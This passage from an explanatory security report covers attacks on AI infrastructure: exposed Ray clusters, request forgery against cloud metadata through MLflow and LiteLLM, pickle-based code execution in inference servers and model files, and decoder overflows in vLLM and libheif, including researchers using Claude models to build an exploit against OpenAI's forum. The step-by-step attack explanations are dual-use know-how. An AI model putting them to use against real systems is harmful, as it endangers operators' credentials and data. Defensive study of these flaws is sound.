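The security company Oligo gave the main reply in March 2024, when it described a campaign it named ShadowRay. Attackers had been using open Ray clusters since at least September 2023 to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords and cloud keys. Oligo argued that many owners did not know they were at risk. Some deployment guides opened Ray's control panel to every network address, and scanning tools often skipped the flaw because its catalogue entry was marked as disputed.

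In November 2025, Oligo reported a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, in which the attackers used Ray's job system to spread between machines. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Given the recount of LiteLLM gateways, some of this increase may be decoys, which multiply once a flaw becomes well known.

Anyscale is right that a login would not restrict what legitimate users can do, since they are supposed to run code, but it would have kept out the strangers who carried out both campaigns. Anyscale has partly accepted this. After the first campaign it released a tool that checks whether a cluster is reachable from outside, and in late 2025 Ray gained a token-based login, which owners have to switch on.

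Who should fix the missing login depends on whether it counts as a flaw in Ray or in the owner's configuration, but an intruder gets the same access either way. The same question arises for the internal message sockets of inference servers, which developers also designed for trusted networks.

### From a URL field to cloud credentials

A private network protects a service only if the other machines on it do not pass on an outsider's requests. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send a request of the attacker's choosing from inside its own network. In the cloud, the usual target is the metadata service, which issues temporary credentials. The attack works as follows:

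1. The service has a field for a web address, such as a link to a picture or an address for notifications.
2. The attacker enters an address that leads to the metadata service. The attacker's own computer cannot reach this service, which answers only requests from the cloud machine itself.
3. The server sends the request. Because it comes from the right machine, the metadata service treats it as legitimate.
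4. The metadata service returns temporary credentials for the program's cloud account: an identifier, a secret and a session token, with an expiry time.
5. The server passes the response back to the attacker, perhaps as a test result or inside an error message. The attacker can then use the credentials from another computer.

Many AI services have such fields because users want to supply pictures and documents as links. vLLM's picture downloads can reach internal addresses this way, and LMDeploy has also had a request-forgery flaw.

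Some servers send the forged request but do not return the response to the attacker. The attacker then gets no credentials directly but can still learn which internal machines exist, for instance from how long each request takes. In the RAGFlow intrusion that Microsoft investigated, the server fetched an address supplied by the attackers several days before they ran code on it. Microsoft treats this as possible reconnaissance through request forgery and recommends that defenders watch for such requests as an early warning.

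The stolen credentials let the attacker do whatever the program's cloud account is allowed to do. If the account can only read one folder of model files, the attacker can copy those models. If it can read every folder, customers' documents are at risk too. If it can start new machines, the attacker could use them to mine cryptocurrency at the company's expense. If it can change permissions, the attacker may gain control of everything the company has in that cloud.

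The credentials usually expire within hours, but this is weak protection because the attacker can repeat the request and get new ones as long as the flaw remains. If the credentials allow the attacker to create other accounts, the attacker may also set up permanent access before they expire.

### The MLflow flaw of August 2026

MLflow is an open-source program that teams use to record experiments and manage models. It can send a notification, called a webhook, to a web address when, for example, someone registers a new model. When a user tests a webhook, MLflow sends a trial message to the address and displays the full response.

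MITRE's *MLflow* (2026) describes the flaw in this test, CVE-2026-64849. The test required no login. MLflow did check the address a user entered, in order to block internal destinations, but it checked only that first address. An attacker could get past the check in two ways:

- **Redirects.** A web server can answer a request by telling the sender to go to another address. The attacker enters the address of an ordinary public server, which passes the check, and that server redirects MLflow to an internal address. MLflow followed the redirect without checking the new destination.
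- **A changed name record.** Before connecting to a named server, a program looks up the numerical address behind the name. MLflow did this once for the check and again for the connection. An attacker who controls the name can give a public address the first time and an internal one the second time.

In both cases, MLflow checked one destination and connected to another. The test displayed the full response, so the attacker could read whatever the internal service returned, including credentials.

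The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 because the assessor judged that the harm extends beyond MLflow to other systems. Without that judgement, the score would be 8.2. The higher score is more sensible, since credentials for a cloud account are useful mainly outside the program that leaked them.

CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on August 19, two days after the public record appeared. The next day, Arghire (2026) reported in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that attackers were using the flaw to steal credentials and secrets. CISA's listing establishes that attacks took place, but not how many succeeded.

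According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-64849*, MLflow 3.15.0 fixed the flaw by checking the IP address it has actually connected to, and checking again after every redirect. Changing a DNS record no longer helps the attacker, because there is no gap between the check and the connection. This fix is better than a longer list of forbidden addresses, which would still have applied only to the address the user typed.

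For owners who could not upgrade at once, SecureLayer7 advised blocking outside access to the server or switching on MLflow's optional login. Either would have kept strangers away from the test, but an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, could still have forged requests. The attacks in August therefore depended on two weaknesses, since anyone could reach the server and it could be made to send requests inward. Without the second weakness, an open server would have exposed only MLflow's own data.

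### How session tokens interrupt the chain

Amazon's original metadata service gave credentials to any program on the machine that sent a plain request to the right address. In the second version, IMDSv2, the program must first get a session token by sending a PUT request, a type that web services normally use to store data. It must then include the token in a header of every later request.

Mandatory session tokens stop most request forgery between steps 2 and 4, because the attacker typically controls only the address. A server that downloads a picture sends a GET request, the standard type for fetching data. The attacker cannot change it to PUT or add a header, so the metadata service rejects the request. The MLflow record describes control over the destination but not the headers, so mandatory tokens should have protected the credentials, although attackers could still have reached other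 internal services.

The tokens help only if they are mandatory. Amazon lets owners run both versions side by side so that older programs keep working, and an attacker can ignore the tokens if the original version is still available. Google's and Microsoft's clouds instead require a fixed header in each request, which also stops an attacker who controls only the address.

Wiz got past the tokens using LiteLLM, a gateway that gives callers more control over the requests it forwards. A LiteLLM administrator can create a route that forwards requests to any address, and LiteLLM does not check whether that address is internal. Callers can also add their own headers to the forwarded request, which is a documented feature. Wiz used these features to send the headers that IMDSv2 requires and obtained the gateway's cloud credentials.

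This method requires the master key, and as of September no one had reported its use against a real gateway. But if a gateway accepts the example key printed in the setup guide, an outsider could use that key to get into the owner's cloud account without exploiting a software bug. Wiz concedes that the forwarding feature arguably works as intended, because LiteLLM treats administrators as trusted. The issue has no CVE number and no fix.

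Session tokens also don't stop an intruder who can already run code on the machine, because that code can send both requests just as a legitimate program does.

### An attack on a LiteLLM gateway, step by step

In August 2026, Microsoft published a stage-by-stage account of the LiteLLM intrusion. The intruders probably got in by combining the LiteLLM flaw with BadHost, starting from a service that strangers could reach and a login check they could bypass.

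The intruders' code first searched the gateway's environment variables for keys and other secrets, then sent the results to a server they controlled. It tried three programs for sending the data, in case one was missing or blocked. The intruders then installed more software under names resembling those of ordinary Linux services, so that an administrator checking the list of running programs might not notice it.

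The intruders then prepared the machine for mining by adjusting the processor's settings to suit the mining software, searching for other people's miners and deleting the scheduled tasks that would have restarted them. They evidently expected to find rivals there, which is consistent with the number of visitors that decoys attract.

The intruders used the database password from the gateway to open a separate cloud service. They copied LiteLLM tables from it and sent the contents out in small pieces. Isolating the gateway's container from its neighbours would therefore not have protected the tables.

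The intruders also added their own key for SSH, the standard program for remote logins, to a service account so they could return without using LiteLLM. They set up scheduled tasks and loops to restart their programs if somebody stopped them, and marked some files as immutable so an ordinary delete command would fail.

Updating LiteLLM closes the intruders' original way in but leaves their software on the machine. Rebuilding the machine removes that software, but the stolen provider keys keep working until the owner cancels them. The owner should cancel the old keys immediately but enter new ones only on the rebuilt gateway, because the intruders could otherwise steal those too.

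Microsoft recommends keeping provider keys in a managed secret store instead of in environment variables. That would have defeated the simple search that began this attack. It helps less against a more patient intruder, because the gateway needs the keys in its memory to use them. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that attackers have already queried LiteLLM's running process for its master key.

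Spending limits would reduce the value of stolen keys. Microsoft advises giving each team its own gateway key with such a limit. A stolen key with a limit of $500 a month can cost its owner at most that much each month. The provider keys stored in the gateway need separate limits at the provider, since a thief who has one can bypass the gateway.

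## Messages and model files that run code when loaded

An inference server often turns bytes back into program objects, for instance when one of its processes receives a message from another or when it loads a model from disk. In some formats, those bytes can include instructions that the program carries out as it reads them. Anyone who can send such a message, or get a company to load such a model file, can run code on the machine without exploiting a memory error or using a stolen key.

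### Why pickled data can run code

Serialization turns a program's objects into bytes that it can store or send, and deserialization reverses this. Some formats hold only data. A JSON file, for example, contains text, numbers and lists, and the code of the program that reads it determines what happens to them.

Pickle, a format built into Python, can store almost any Python object because it records the steps for rebuilding the object. If a program pickles a date, the result contains instructions to import Python's date class and call it with a year, month and day. The same kind of instruction can call other functions, including those that start programs, and whoever writes the pickle chooses the function. Orca Security's *SGLang LLM Framework RCE Vulnerabilities* points out that Python's documentation warns against unpickling untrusted data.

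Unlike a memory overflow, a malicious pickle can run an attacker's code without any read or write outside the program's reserved memory. The format works as its designers intended, and the mistake is to accept the data from someone untrusted. Address randomization doesn't help, because the attacker supplies the function's name and doesn't need its address. A memory-safe language doesn't help either, since Python is one.

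Unsafe deserialization and memory corruption can occur together. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) describes a vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-62164, as unsafe deserialization, but the flaw involved an out-of-bounds write in the code that expands a compactly stored tensor. Replacing pickle would probably not have prevented that write.

Checking the rebuilt object is too late, because the instructions that rebuild it have already run. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes this mistake in LMDeploy, which unpickled a message before checking whether it was the expected type.

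### How one shortcut spread between projects

The Python version of the messaging library ZeroMQ has a convenience function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. In 2024, Oligo, the company that reported the attacks on Ray clusters, found that Meta's Llama Stack used this function on a network socket that required no login. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how the company then found nearly identical code in other inference software:

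| Project | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON | October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default | May 2025 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender has a secret key | May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact data format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Released incomplete fixes | Still vulnerable at the time of the report |
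| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | None | Still vulnerable at the time of the report |

Oligo published the findings together in November 2025. There is strong evidence that two of the projects copied code. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) traces the root cause to Meta's code, but Oligo's account does not show that vLLM or NVIDIA copied from Meta. The vLLM and NVIDIA developers may have used the same ZeroMQ function independently, and Oligo criticises that function's documentation for not warning of the danger. A search for copied files would miss a project that used the function independently, so it is better to search for the function.

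The repairs also differ in strength. With JSON or MessagePack, the message can no longer name a function to run. NVIDIA's repair uses an HMAC, a short code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key and discards the message if the codes differ. This blocks attackers who lack the key, but an intruder on any machine that holds it can still send a malicious pickle.

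Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the open internet by searching for the bytes that begin a ZeroMQ connection. The company said some clearly belonged to inference servers in commercial use. But many other kinds of software use the ZeroMQ messaging library, so the count does not show how many AI servers would unpickle a message from a stranger.

### SGLang and LMCache in 2026

Even after earlier cases were publicized, Orca Security reported three more vulnerabilities in SGLang in 2026, all caused by unpickling untrusted data. It counted more than 20 places in SGLang's code that load pickles. Outsiders may not be able to reach all of them, but the developers have to check each one, and a later change to the network code could expose one that was previously safe.

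CipherWatch's *KTransformers AI Inference Framework Exposes Unauthenticated RCE via Pickle Deserialization* (2026) reports the same flaw in KTransformers, a program that speeds up language models. Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) reports it in LightLLM, another inference server, where the messages arrived over WebSocket, a standard channel for web programs. The danger comes from pickle, so removing ZeroMQ would not have fixed the flaw in LightLLM.

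The most serious recent case is CVE-2026-105192 in LMCache, which stores KV-cache data so that servers such as vLLM can reuse it. In its multiprocess mode, LMCache runs as a separate server, and the model's workers connect to it over ZeroMQ without a login. One kind of message contained pickled data, which the server unpickled while reading the message, before checking its type. An attacker could therefore run code on the server by sending a single message.

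The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw on October 7, 2026, with a severity score of 9.8. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that every version since October 2025 was then vulnerable and no fix existed. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), dated October 16, lists version 0.5.6 as fixed. For up to nine days, therefore, operators could only restrict access to the port or stop using the mode.

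The new version replaces pickle with MessagePack and accepts only data types on an approved list. The official container also no longer runs as root, which limits what an intruder could do after exploiting some other flaw. The message format has changed, so operators presumably have to upgrade the cache server and all its workers together.

The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user filed six other security reports about LMCache, some of which alleged that outsiders could read tenants' cached data. The maintainers had not confirmed any of them by October 7. Removing pickle would not prevent the alleged access, because a safe message format does not restrict who can request data.

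### Does it help that the sockets are internal?

Developers often defend these sockets by saying that only other machines in the same cluster should reach them. This is right for some installations. LMCache's server listens only on its own machine by default, and a copy that runs inside a single vLLM process opens no port, so an outsider on the internet cannot attack either one directly.

However, the main reason to run a separate cache server is to spread a model over several machines, which requires opening the socket to the network. LMCache's example for Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers, made the server listen on every network interface. An operator who followed the example would have exposed the port to anyone the surrounding network let through. KTransformers also listened on every interface.

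A service may listen on other addresses even when its operator specifies a private one. In one flaw, CVE-2025-47277, vLLM passed a private address to a PyTorch component that listened on all interfaces anyway. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, PyTorch used the address only on the client's side, and its developers considered this intentional. vLLM then added a workaround that forces the component to listen only on the chosen address.

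LMDeploy's flaw, CVE-2026-76850, shows that a firewall against incoming connections can also fail. In the mode that splits prompt processing and answer generation between machines, LMDeploy had a web route that let a caller give the engine its partner's address. The route required no login unless the operator had set API keys. An attacker could give the address of their own machine, and the engine would connect to it and unpickle whatever came back. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* notes that the first report had the direction of the connection wrong, so an operator who relied on that report might have blocked the incoming port and left the outgoing connection open. LMDeploy released a fix on August 19, three weeks after the report.

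An intruder who breaks into one poorly protected container could also use an internal socket to take over the GPU machines. vLLM's connection to Mooncake, a system for moving KV-cache data between machines, had such a flaw in 2025. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025) scores it 9.0, even though the assessor assumed the attacker was on a neighbouring network and already had some privileges.

Operators should use a private network because it makes an attack less likely, but having one is a poor reason to keep pickle. The developers who replaced pickle with JSON or MessagePack made the code safer for every operator, including those who configure their network badly.

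### Model files and the limits of "safe" loading

Model files pose a similar problem, except that the victim fetches the malicious data. PyTorch has long used pickle to save models. An attacker can upload a model containing malicious code to a site such as the Hugging Face Hub, which hosts more than two million models. When someone loads the attacker's model, the code runs with that person's access to files and keys. Datasets can also come with loading scripts that run code.

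*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how five machine-learning frameworks and five model-sharing sites handle this risk. It also examines the code of two tools that promised safe loading of complete models: Keras, a popular interface for building neural networks, and Skops, which saves models from the library scikit-learn. Both tools describe a model in JSON, but the researchers still found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a model run code when loaded.

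In Keras, the JSON names the Python component to use for each layer, and Keras imports it. The first flaw arose because Keras accepted almost any function there, including one that starts other programs. Its developers responded by allowing imports only from a short list of modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers then found that a model could use one of Keras's own functions to turn off safe mode while loading, and then load a second model without restrictions. The third flaw was that Keras ignored the safe-mode setting for files in an older format and gave no warning.

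Two of the Skops flaws came from a mismatch like the one in MLflow's webhook test. Skops checked one part of a component's name and used another, so a user could approve a harmless number type and get a dangerous function. In the third flaw, Skops switched to a pickle-based loader if a file was not in the Skops format. The developers of both tools have fixed all six flaws.

JSON is still safer than pickle for passing messages, as Meta's repair shows, but if a program uses the JSON text to choose which function to import and call, an attacker has much the same opportunity as with pickle. Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code" and that it no longer regarded Keras's safe mode as a security boundary.

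The researchers also uploaded their test files to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws had become public. The site combines four scanners and displays the most severe result:

| Test file | Label displayed |
|---|---|
| Keras, dangerous function used as a layer | Unsafe |
| Keras, safe mode turned off during loading | None, because one scanner never finished |
| Keras, older file format | Unsafe |
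| Skops, both name-checking flaws | Safe |
| Skops, switch to the pickle-based loader | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmless custom code | Unsafe |

No scanner supported the Skops format, so a "Safe" label meant only that none of them had found anything. One scanner recognised a malicious pickle under some file extensions and missed the same file under others.

In a survey, 53 people with experience of sharing or loading models rated how comfortable they would be running short pieces of loading code. With Keras's safe mode on, average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. The sample was small and was recruited through social media and personal contacts. Some increase in comfort is reasonable, because safe mode blocks the simplest attack. But since only 8 people were still worried, most respondents evidently expected more protection than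 it gave.

### Monitoring a model while it loads

Scanners mostly look for known patterns in a file. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) instead ran models and recorded what they did to the computer. Their idea is that most software's behavior varies too much to be covered by a short list of permitted actions, but models in the same framework behave alike. While loading, a PyTorch model has to read its own file and reserve memory, but it has no obvious reason to contact a remote server or start another program.

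Their tool, RE-MOAT, monitors system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. It works in three stages:

1. The team ran 600 harmless models that it had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and listed the actions it saw during loading and during use. An analyst checked by hand that an untrusted model could not abuse each new action before adding it to the permitted list.
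2. To test a model, RE-MOAT first starts the framework and completes its usual preparations. It then marks the beginning and end of the loading or answering phase, so that the framework's own start-up does not cause false alarms.
3. Any action in between that is not on the list for that framework and phase triggers an alarm.

The lists are short, with 4 to 21 entries each. The researchers estimate that an experienced analyst could add a new framework in one or two working days.

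RE-MOAT detected all 31 test attacks, most of which used known framework vulnerabilities. None of its rules referred to a particular vulnerability, so the result is fair evidence that RE-MOAT could catch new ones. It also helped the team notice another way to bypass Keras's safe mode, using a layer that loads a second model from outside.

The team then loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed all 23 were malicious. That is about 3 in 10,000, far below what scanner reports might suggest. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models across 1.41 million repositories. Unlike scanners, which often flag files because they could run code, RE-MOAT flags files that did something unexpected.

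The true number of malicious files may be higher. The team inspected only the files the tool flagged, so it could not know how many attacks the tool missed. It also excluded 10,815 files, 12% of those it collected, because they needed extra software. It tested only loading, so it would have missed an attack that began when the model received its first request.

A comparison on 334 PyTorch models from earlier research depends heavily on the definition of "malicious". The team relabelled 21 models as harmless, mainly because their hidden code only printed a message:

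| Tool | Harmless models flagged, new labels | Malicious models missed, new labels | Harmless models flagged, old labels | Malicious models missed, old labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-MOAT | 0 of 275 | 0 of 59 | 0 of 254 | 21 of 80 |
| PickleBall, which restricts each pickle to the operations its library needs | 73 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| ModelScan, which searches for known patterns | 35 | 5 | 16 | 7 |
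| PyTorch's restricted loading | 117 | 0 | 96 | 0 |

The new labels are defensible, since printing a message does no harm. But someone who hides a harmless message in a model may be testing whether an attack would work, and a company might want to know. RE-MOAT's more important advantage is that it raised no false alarms under either set of labels. PyTorch's restricted loading rejected over a third of the harmless models, which gives users a reason to turn it off.

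The RE-MOAT scanner records forbidden actions but doesn't prevent them, so a company would have to run it on an isolated machine without valuable keys. Code in a malicious model could also detect the monitoring and behave normally until somebody loads the model elsewhere. The researchers knew of no model that did this, but attackers have had little reason to try while few companies monitor models this way.

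### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

PyTorch's restricted loading still reads pickle, but permits only tensors and simple types. In 2025 a flaw in it, CVE-2025-32434, let a model file run code despite the restriction, according to Cybersecurity Help. The safetensors format avoids pickle and has no instruction for calling a function. Each file contains a short JSON header that gives every tensor's name, number type, shape and position, followed by raw numbers.

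A program that reads a safetensors file still has to compare the declared sizes with the actual data to avoid a memory overflow. A bigger limitation is that the file stores the model's numbers but not the code for its layers or the configuration that specifies how to arrange them, and the program needs all three to run the model.

CVE-2026-4372 was a vulnerability in how Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, handled a model's configuration file. Transformers has a setting that refuses code from a model's repository, but it could also download kernels, which are fast GPU routines, from the Hub. VPN Central's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs* describes how a field in the configuration file could name an attacker's repository as the source of a kernel. Transformers then downloaded and ran that repository's code, even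 if the user had refused outside code. Storing the weights as safetensors would not have prevented the attack, because the malicious field was in the configuration file.

Pluto Security found that the attack worked only on library versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the user had installed the optional kernels package. The public record lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Hugging Face introduced the flaw in August 2025 and fixed it in March 2026, and Pluto disclosed it in June. The fixed library ignores the dangerous fields in downloaded configurations and accepts kernels only from one approved repository. Users still run code downloaded from that repository, so their safety depends on who can publish to it.

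A flaw in vLLM, CVE-2026-41523, let a malicious model from Hugging Face run code on the server when Python was running in optimized mode. vLLM loads the activation function that a model specifies, a small calculation applied between the model's layers, and it checked this choice with an assertion. Programmers use assertions mainly to catch their own mistakes during testing, and Python skips them in optimized mode without an error message.

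NVD correctly describes the attacker as unauthenticated, but this makes the attack sound easier than it is, because the operator has to use optimized mode and load the attacker's model. Version 0.22.0 fixed the flaw. An ordinary condition that raises an error would have worked in both modes, and tests in normal mode could not have revealed the difference.

### Signed files and the exposed SageMaker key

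A company can also check a file's digital signature before loading it, to confirm who published it. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the file afterwards, the check fails. This prevents an outsider from replacing a trusted model unnoticed, but it does not make the contents safe, because a publisher can sign a malicious model.

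An HMAC protects a file in a similar way, but the same secret key both creates and checks the HMAC, so anyone who learns the key can forge files. This happened in the Python toolkit for SageMaker, Amazon's service for training and running models. One feature of the toolkit runs a programmer's function on Amazon's machines. It pickles the function, its inputs and its results, stores them in Amazon's S3 storage, and protects them with an HMAC key created for each job.

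The toolkit kept the key in the training container's environment variables, which Amazon's interface for looking up a training job displays in plain text. Patch Day Alert's *Two AWS bugs you'd never have heard about* explains that an attacker who could look up the job and write to its storage folder could read the key, replace a stored pickle and give it a valid code. The toolkit would then accept the pickle and run its instructions.

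The flaw, CVE-2026-1777, has a severity score of 7.2 because the attacker must already have both permissions. Many companies widely grant permission to look up jobs, since it appears to allow only reading. Amazon fixed the flaw in versions 3.2.0 and 2.256.0, which customers have to install themselves. A public-key signature would help only if the toolkit also kept the private key out of the job's description, because the job has to sign its own results.

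On the same day, February 2, Amazon disclosed a second flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2026-1778. To avoid errors while downloading public models, the toolkit's code for Triton turned off the check that a secure web connection leads to the right server. The check stayed off for every secure connection the program made afterwards, so an attacker on the network path could have substituted a malicious model or software package. A publisher's signature on the model would have exposed a substituted model if the customer had obtained the public key over a connection that was still secure.

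## Image, video and file uploads

An ingestion interface is any route by which outside files, links or datasets enter a service to be parsed. Examples include the attachment button on a chat page and a field that accepts an image URL. An attacker who plants a malicious model file has to wait for someone at the company to load it, but a service that accepts uploads routinely opens files from strangers.

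### Decoders run before the model

A service that accepts only text has fairly little to parse, but one that also accepts pictures, sound, video and documents needs a decoder for each format. Many decoders are C or C++ code that is much older than the AI service. They are often included in another package, so the operator may not know they are there.

File formats can also contain other formats. A video file can store its pictures using any of dozens of compression methods, and a PDF can contain JPEG 2000 images. An operator who accepts video may therefore expose decoders for formats that no customer has ever sent.

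Filters on a model's inputs and outputs do not protect these decoders. An attack on a decoder depends on the file's structure, so the picture can look harmless. The attacker's code may also already be running before the model receives any input. A filter that checks pictures for forbidden content doesn't help either, because it also needs decoded pixels, and if it has its own decoder, attackers have a second target.

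### The vLLM video flaw

GitHub's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* (2026) describes CVE-2026-22778, published on February 2, in which two weaknesses together allowed remote code execution.

If a user sent vLLM an invalid image, the image library Pillow raised an error that included a memory address, and vLLM returned the error message to the user. This undermined address randomization. The advisory estimated that an attacker who knew the address needed about 8 guesses to locate a key library, instead of 4 billion.

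The other was a heap overflow in a JPEG 2000 decoder. vLLM passes videos to OpenCV, a computer-vision library whose Python package contains its own copy of the video software FFmpeg. A video can store its frames as JPEG 2000 pictures, which may have one channel for brightness and two for colour. The colour channels often have half the width and half the height, because people see less detail in colour. At one byte per value, a frame of width W and height H then needs

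- W × H bytes for brightness
- W/2 × H/2 = 0.25 × W × H bytes for each colour channel.

A field in the file can reassign the channels. The decoder applied this field without checking that the data still fitted, so a malicious file could send the brightness data to the memory reserved for a colour channel. The decoder then wrote

W × H − 0.25 × W × H = 0.75 × W × H bytes

past the end of the block, or about 1.6 MB for a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. By overwriting a pointer there, an attacker could make the server run commands.

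A wrong guess would probably crash the server. If the attacker obtained a new address after each restart, each attempt would have a 1 in 8 chance of success, and the chance of succeeding within eight attempts would be 1 − (7/8)⁸, or about 66%. An operator who investigated the first few crashes might still stop the attack.

The flaw affected only servers running a model that accepts video, on versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1. A default installation required no login, and setting an API key did not prevent the attack because one route processed the video before checking the key. A list of approved download sites would have blocked a link to the attacker's own server, but not a malicious video uploaded to an approved site.

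Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw Critical because an attacker needs neither a login nor any action from a victim. It attributes the address leak to the malicious video link, whereas GitHub attributes it to an invalid picture. The difference matters to operators without a video model, whose servers GitLab lists as unaffected. Those servers can't be taken over through this flaw, but one that accepted only pictures would presumably still have leaked addresses that could help an attacker exploit another overflow.

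OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* cites more than 3 million monthly downloads of vLLM. This figure does not support the number in the title, because one company's automated systems may download the same package many times, and only servers with a video model were at risk.

Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. GitHub's advisory links to three code changes without describing them. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* entry links to only two and classifies the flaw only as an information leak. Those two changes therefore probably keep memory addresses out of error messages, and the third probably deals with the decoder. Either fix alone would have broken this attack. But if vLLM had fixed only the leak, a malicious video could still have crashed the server, and another leak would have made the takeover practical again.

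### How a picture led to OpenAI's code

The open-source library libheif decodes HEIF, the default format for iPhone photos, and the related format AVIF. In January, CERT/CC's *Libheif uncompressed codec lacks bounds check leading to application crash* (2026) described a memory error in libheif. In September, the security company Hacktron published HEIF Heist, a series of attacks on services that use such decoders.

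The series began with OpenAI's community forum, which runs on the discussion software Discourse. rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, explain that Discourse's usual image checker did not support HEIF. Discourse therefore passed HEIF files to the conversion program ImageMagick, which used libheif to decode them. The attack took three days in July:

1. On July 23, the team asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect the copy of libheif in Discourse's container. The model found that the copy lacked an earlier repair and still had a heap overflow.
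2. The next day, Opus 4.8 wrote an exploit that worked only with address randomization turned off. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening, and the new model produced a working exploit for a local Mac within three hours, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*. It then adapted the exploit to Discourse's usual environment.
3. On July 25, the team uploaded a picture that ran code on the forum's server.
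4. OpenAI's sign-in system gave the forum's login tokens more permissions than they needed. The team used this second flaw to take over employees' accounts for ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. From one account, it opened a harmless pull request, or proposed code change, in OpenAI's internal repository.

The researchers showed with the pull request that they could act in the repository as an employee. They stopped there and say they avoided learning anything sensitive. They also claim that an attacker could have reached Slack and email, but they infer this from the services that people can connect to these accounts.

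*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". This does not establish what the team read. According to OffSeq's *AI-Built Exploit and Sign-In Flaw Opened Path to Internal OpenAI Code* (2026), OpenAI's review found limited read access to repository metadata and code changes, and no confirmed access to Slack messages.

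OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed the sign-in flaw about 14 hours after the report, and later paid a $6,500 bounty. It said the payment covered only the flaw on its own side and that its bounty program had "explicitly excluded" tests of the forum, which Discourse hosts. Discourse had a fix ready within two days and began running image processing in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach.

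Trent (2026) argues in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* that the case was a failure of patching and identity management, not a flaw in OpenAI's model software. The published evidence supports this. The picture was uploaded to the forum, and nobody has shown that ChatGPT's own image upload had the same problem. The forum's image decoder still provided a route to OpenAI's code because the forum and the code used the same sign-in system.

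### HEIF Heist beyond OpenAI

The evidence for the other targets is uneven. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* lists what the attacks could have achieved and links to support for most of the claims:

| Target | Claimed result | Supporting link |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse | Code execution by a logged-in user | Discourse's advisory |
| Next.js, a web framework | Code execution without a login | Security release from Vercel, its developer |
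| GitHub Enterprise | Code execution by a logged-in user | GitHub's release notes |
| Meta's main products | Code execution through an image upload | Advisory from the libheif project |
| Slack | Code execution that exposes files | Short video |
| An unnamed service | Theft of users' tokens and Amazon access tokens | None |

The claims about Discourse, Next.js and GitHub are the best supported, because the companies responsible for the software published their own notices. An advisory from libheif can confirm a flaw in the library, but not that an attacker could have run code at Meta. Hacktron's page doesn't link to any statement from Meta or Slack. It also lists a "dump" of OpenAI's private repositories among the possible results, although the published account describes only a pull request.

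Vercel disclosed the Next.js flaw on August 25 and said that applications on its own hosting service were protected because it had turned off AVIF processing there. Users who host Next.js themselves had to install version 15.5.24 or 16.3.3, which pass AVIF images through unchanged.

Hacktron sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the attention. According to a banner above Jaiswal's *Breaking into PostHog*, OpenAI is now working with Hacktron to find vulnerabilities. Neither fact undermines the vendors' advisories, but both are reasons to want more evidence than a short video for the remaining claims.

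HEIF Heist is a class of attacks, so one update may not stop them all. Cybersecurity Help's May bulletin, *Multiple vulnerabilities in libheif*, lists 22 flaws. The flaw used against the forum was fixed in version 1.22.0, but Hacktron recommends 1.23.2 or later. Rapid7 (2026) describes an earlier fix whose new safety check contained an integer overflow, so a crafted file could bypass it and cause the same out-of-bounds read.

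### The Pillow fixes of October 2026

Most machine-learning projects install Pillow. Version 13.0.0, released on October 16, fixed many security flaws. The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) describes four in detail:

| Flaw | Trigger | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG data in FlashPix files | Opening a crafted file, if the optional olefile package is present | Code execution |
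| CVE-2026-112900 | Opening an EPS file whose name the attacker controls, if the program Ghostscript is present | Code execution |
| CVE-2026-112403 | Making a thumbnail of a crafted lossless JPEG | Crash |
| CVE-2026-112393 | Saving a compressed TIFF to memory | Crash, or code execution with the help of a second weakness |

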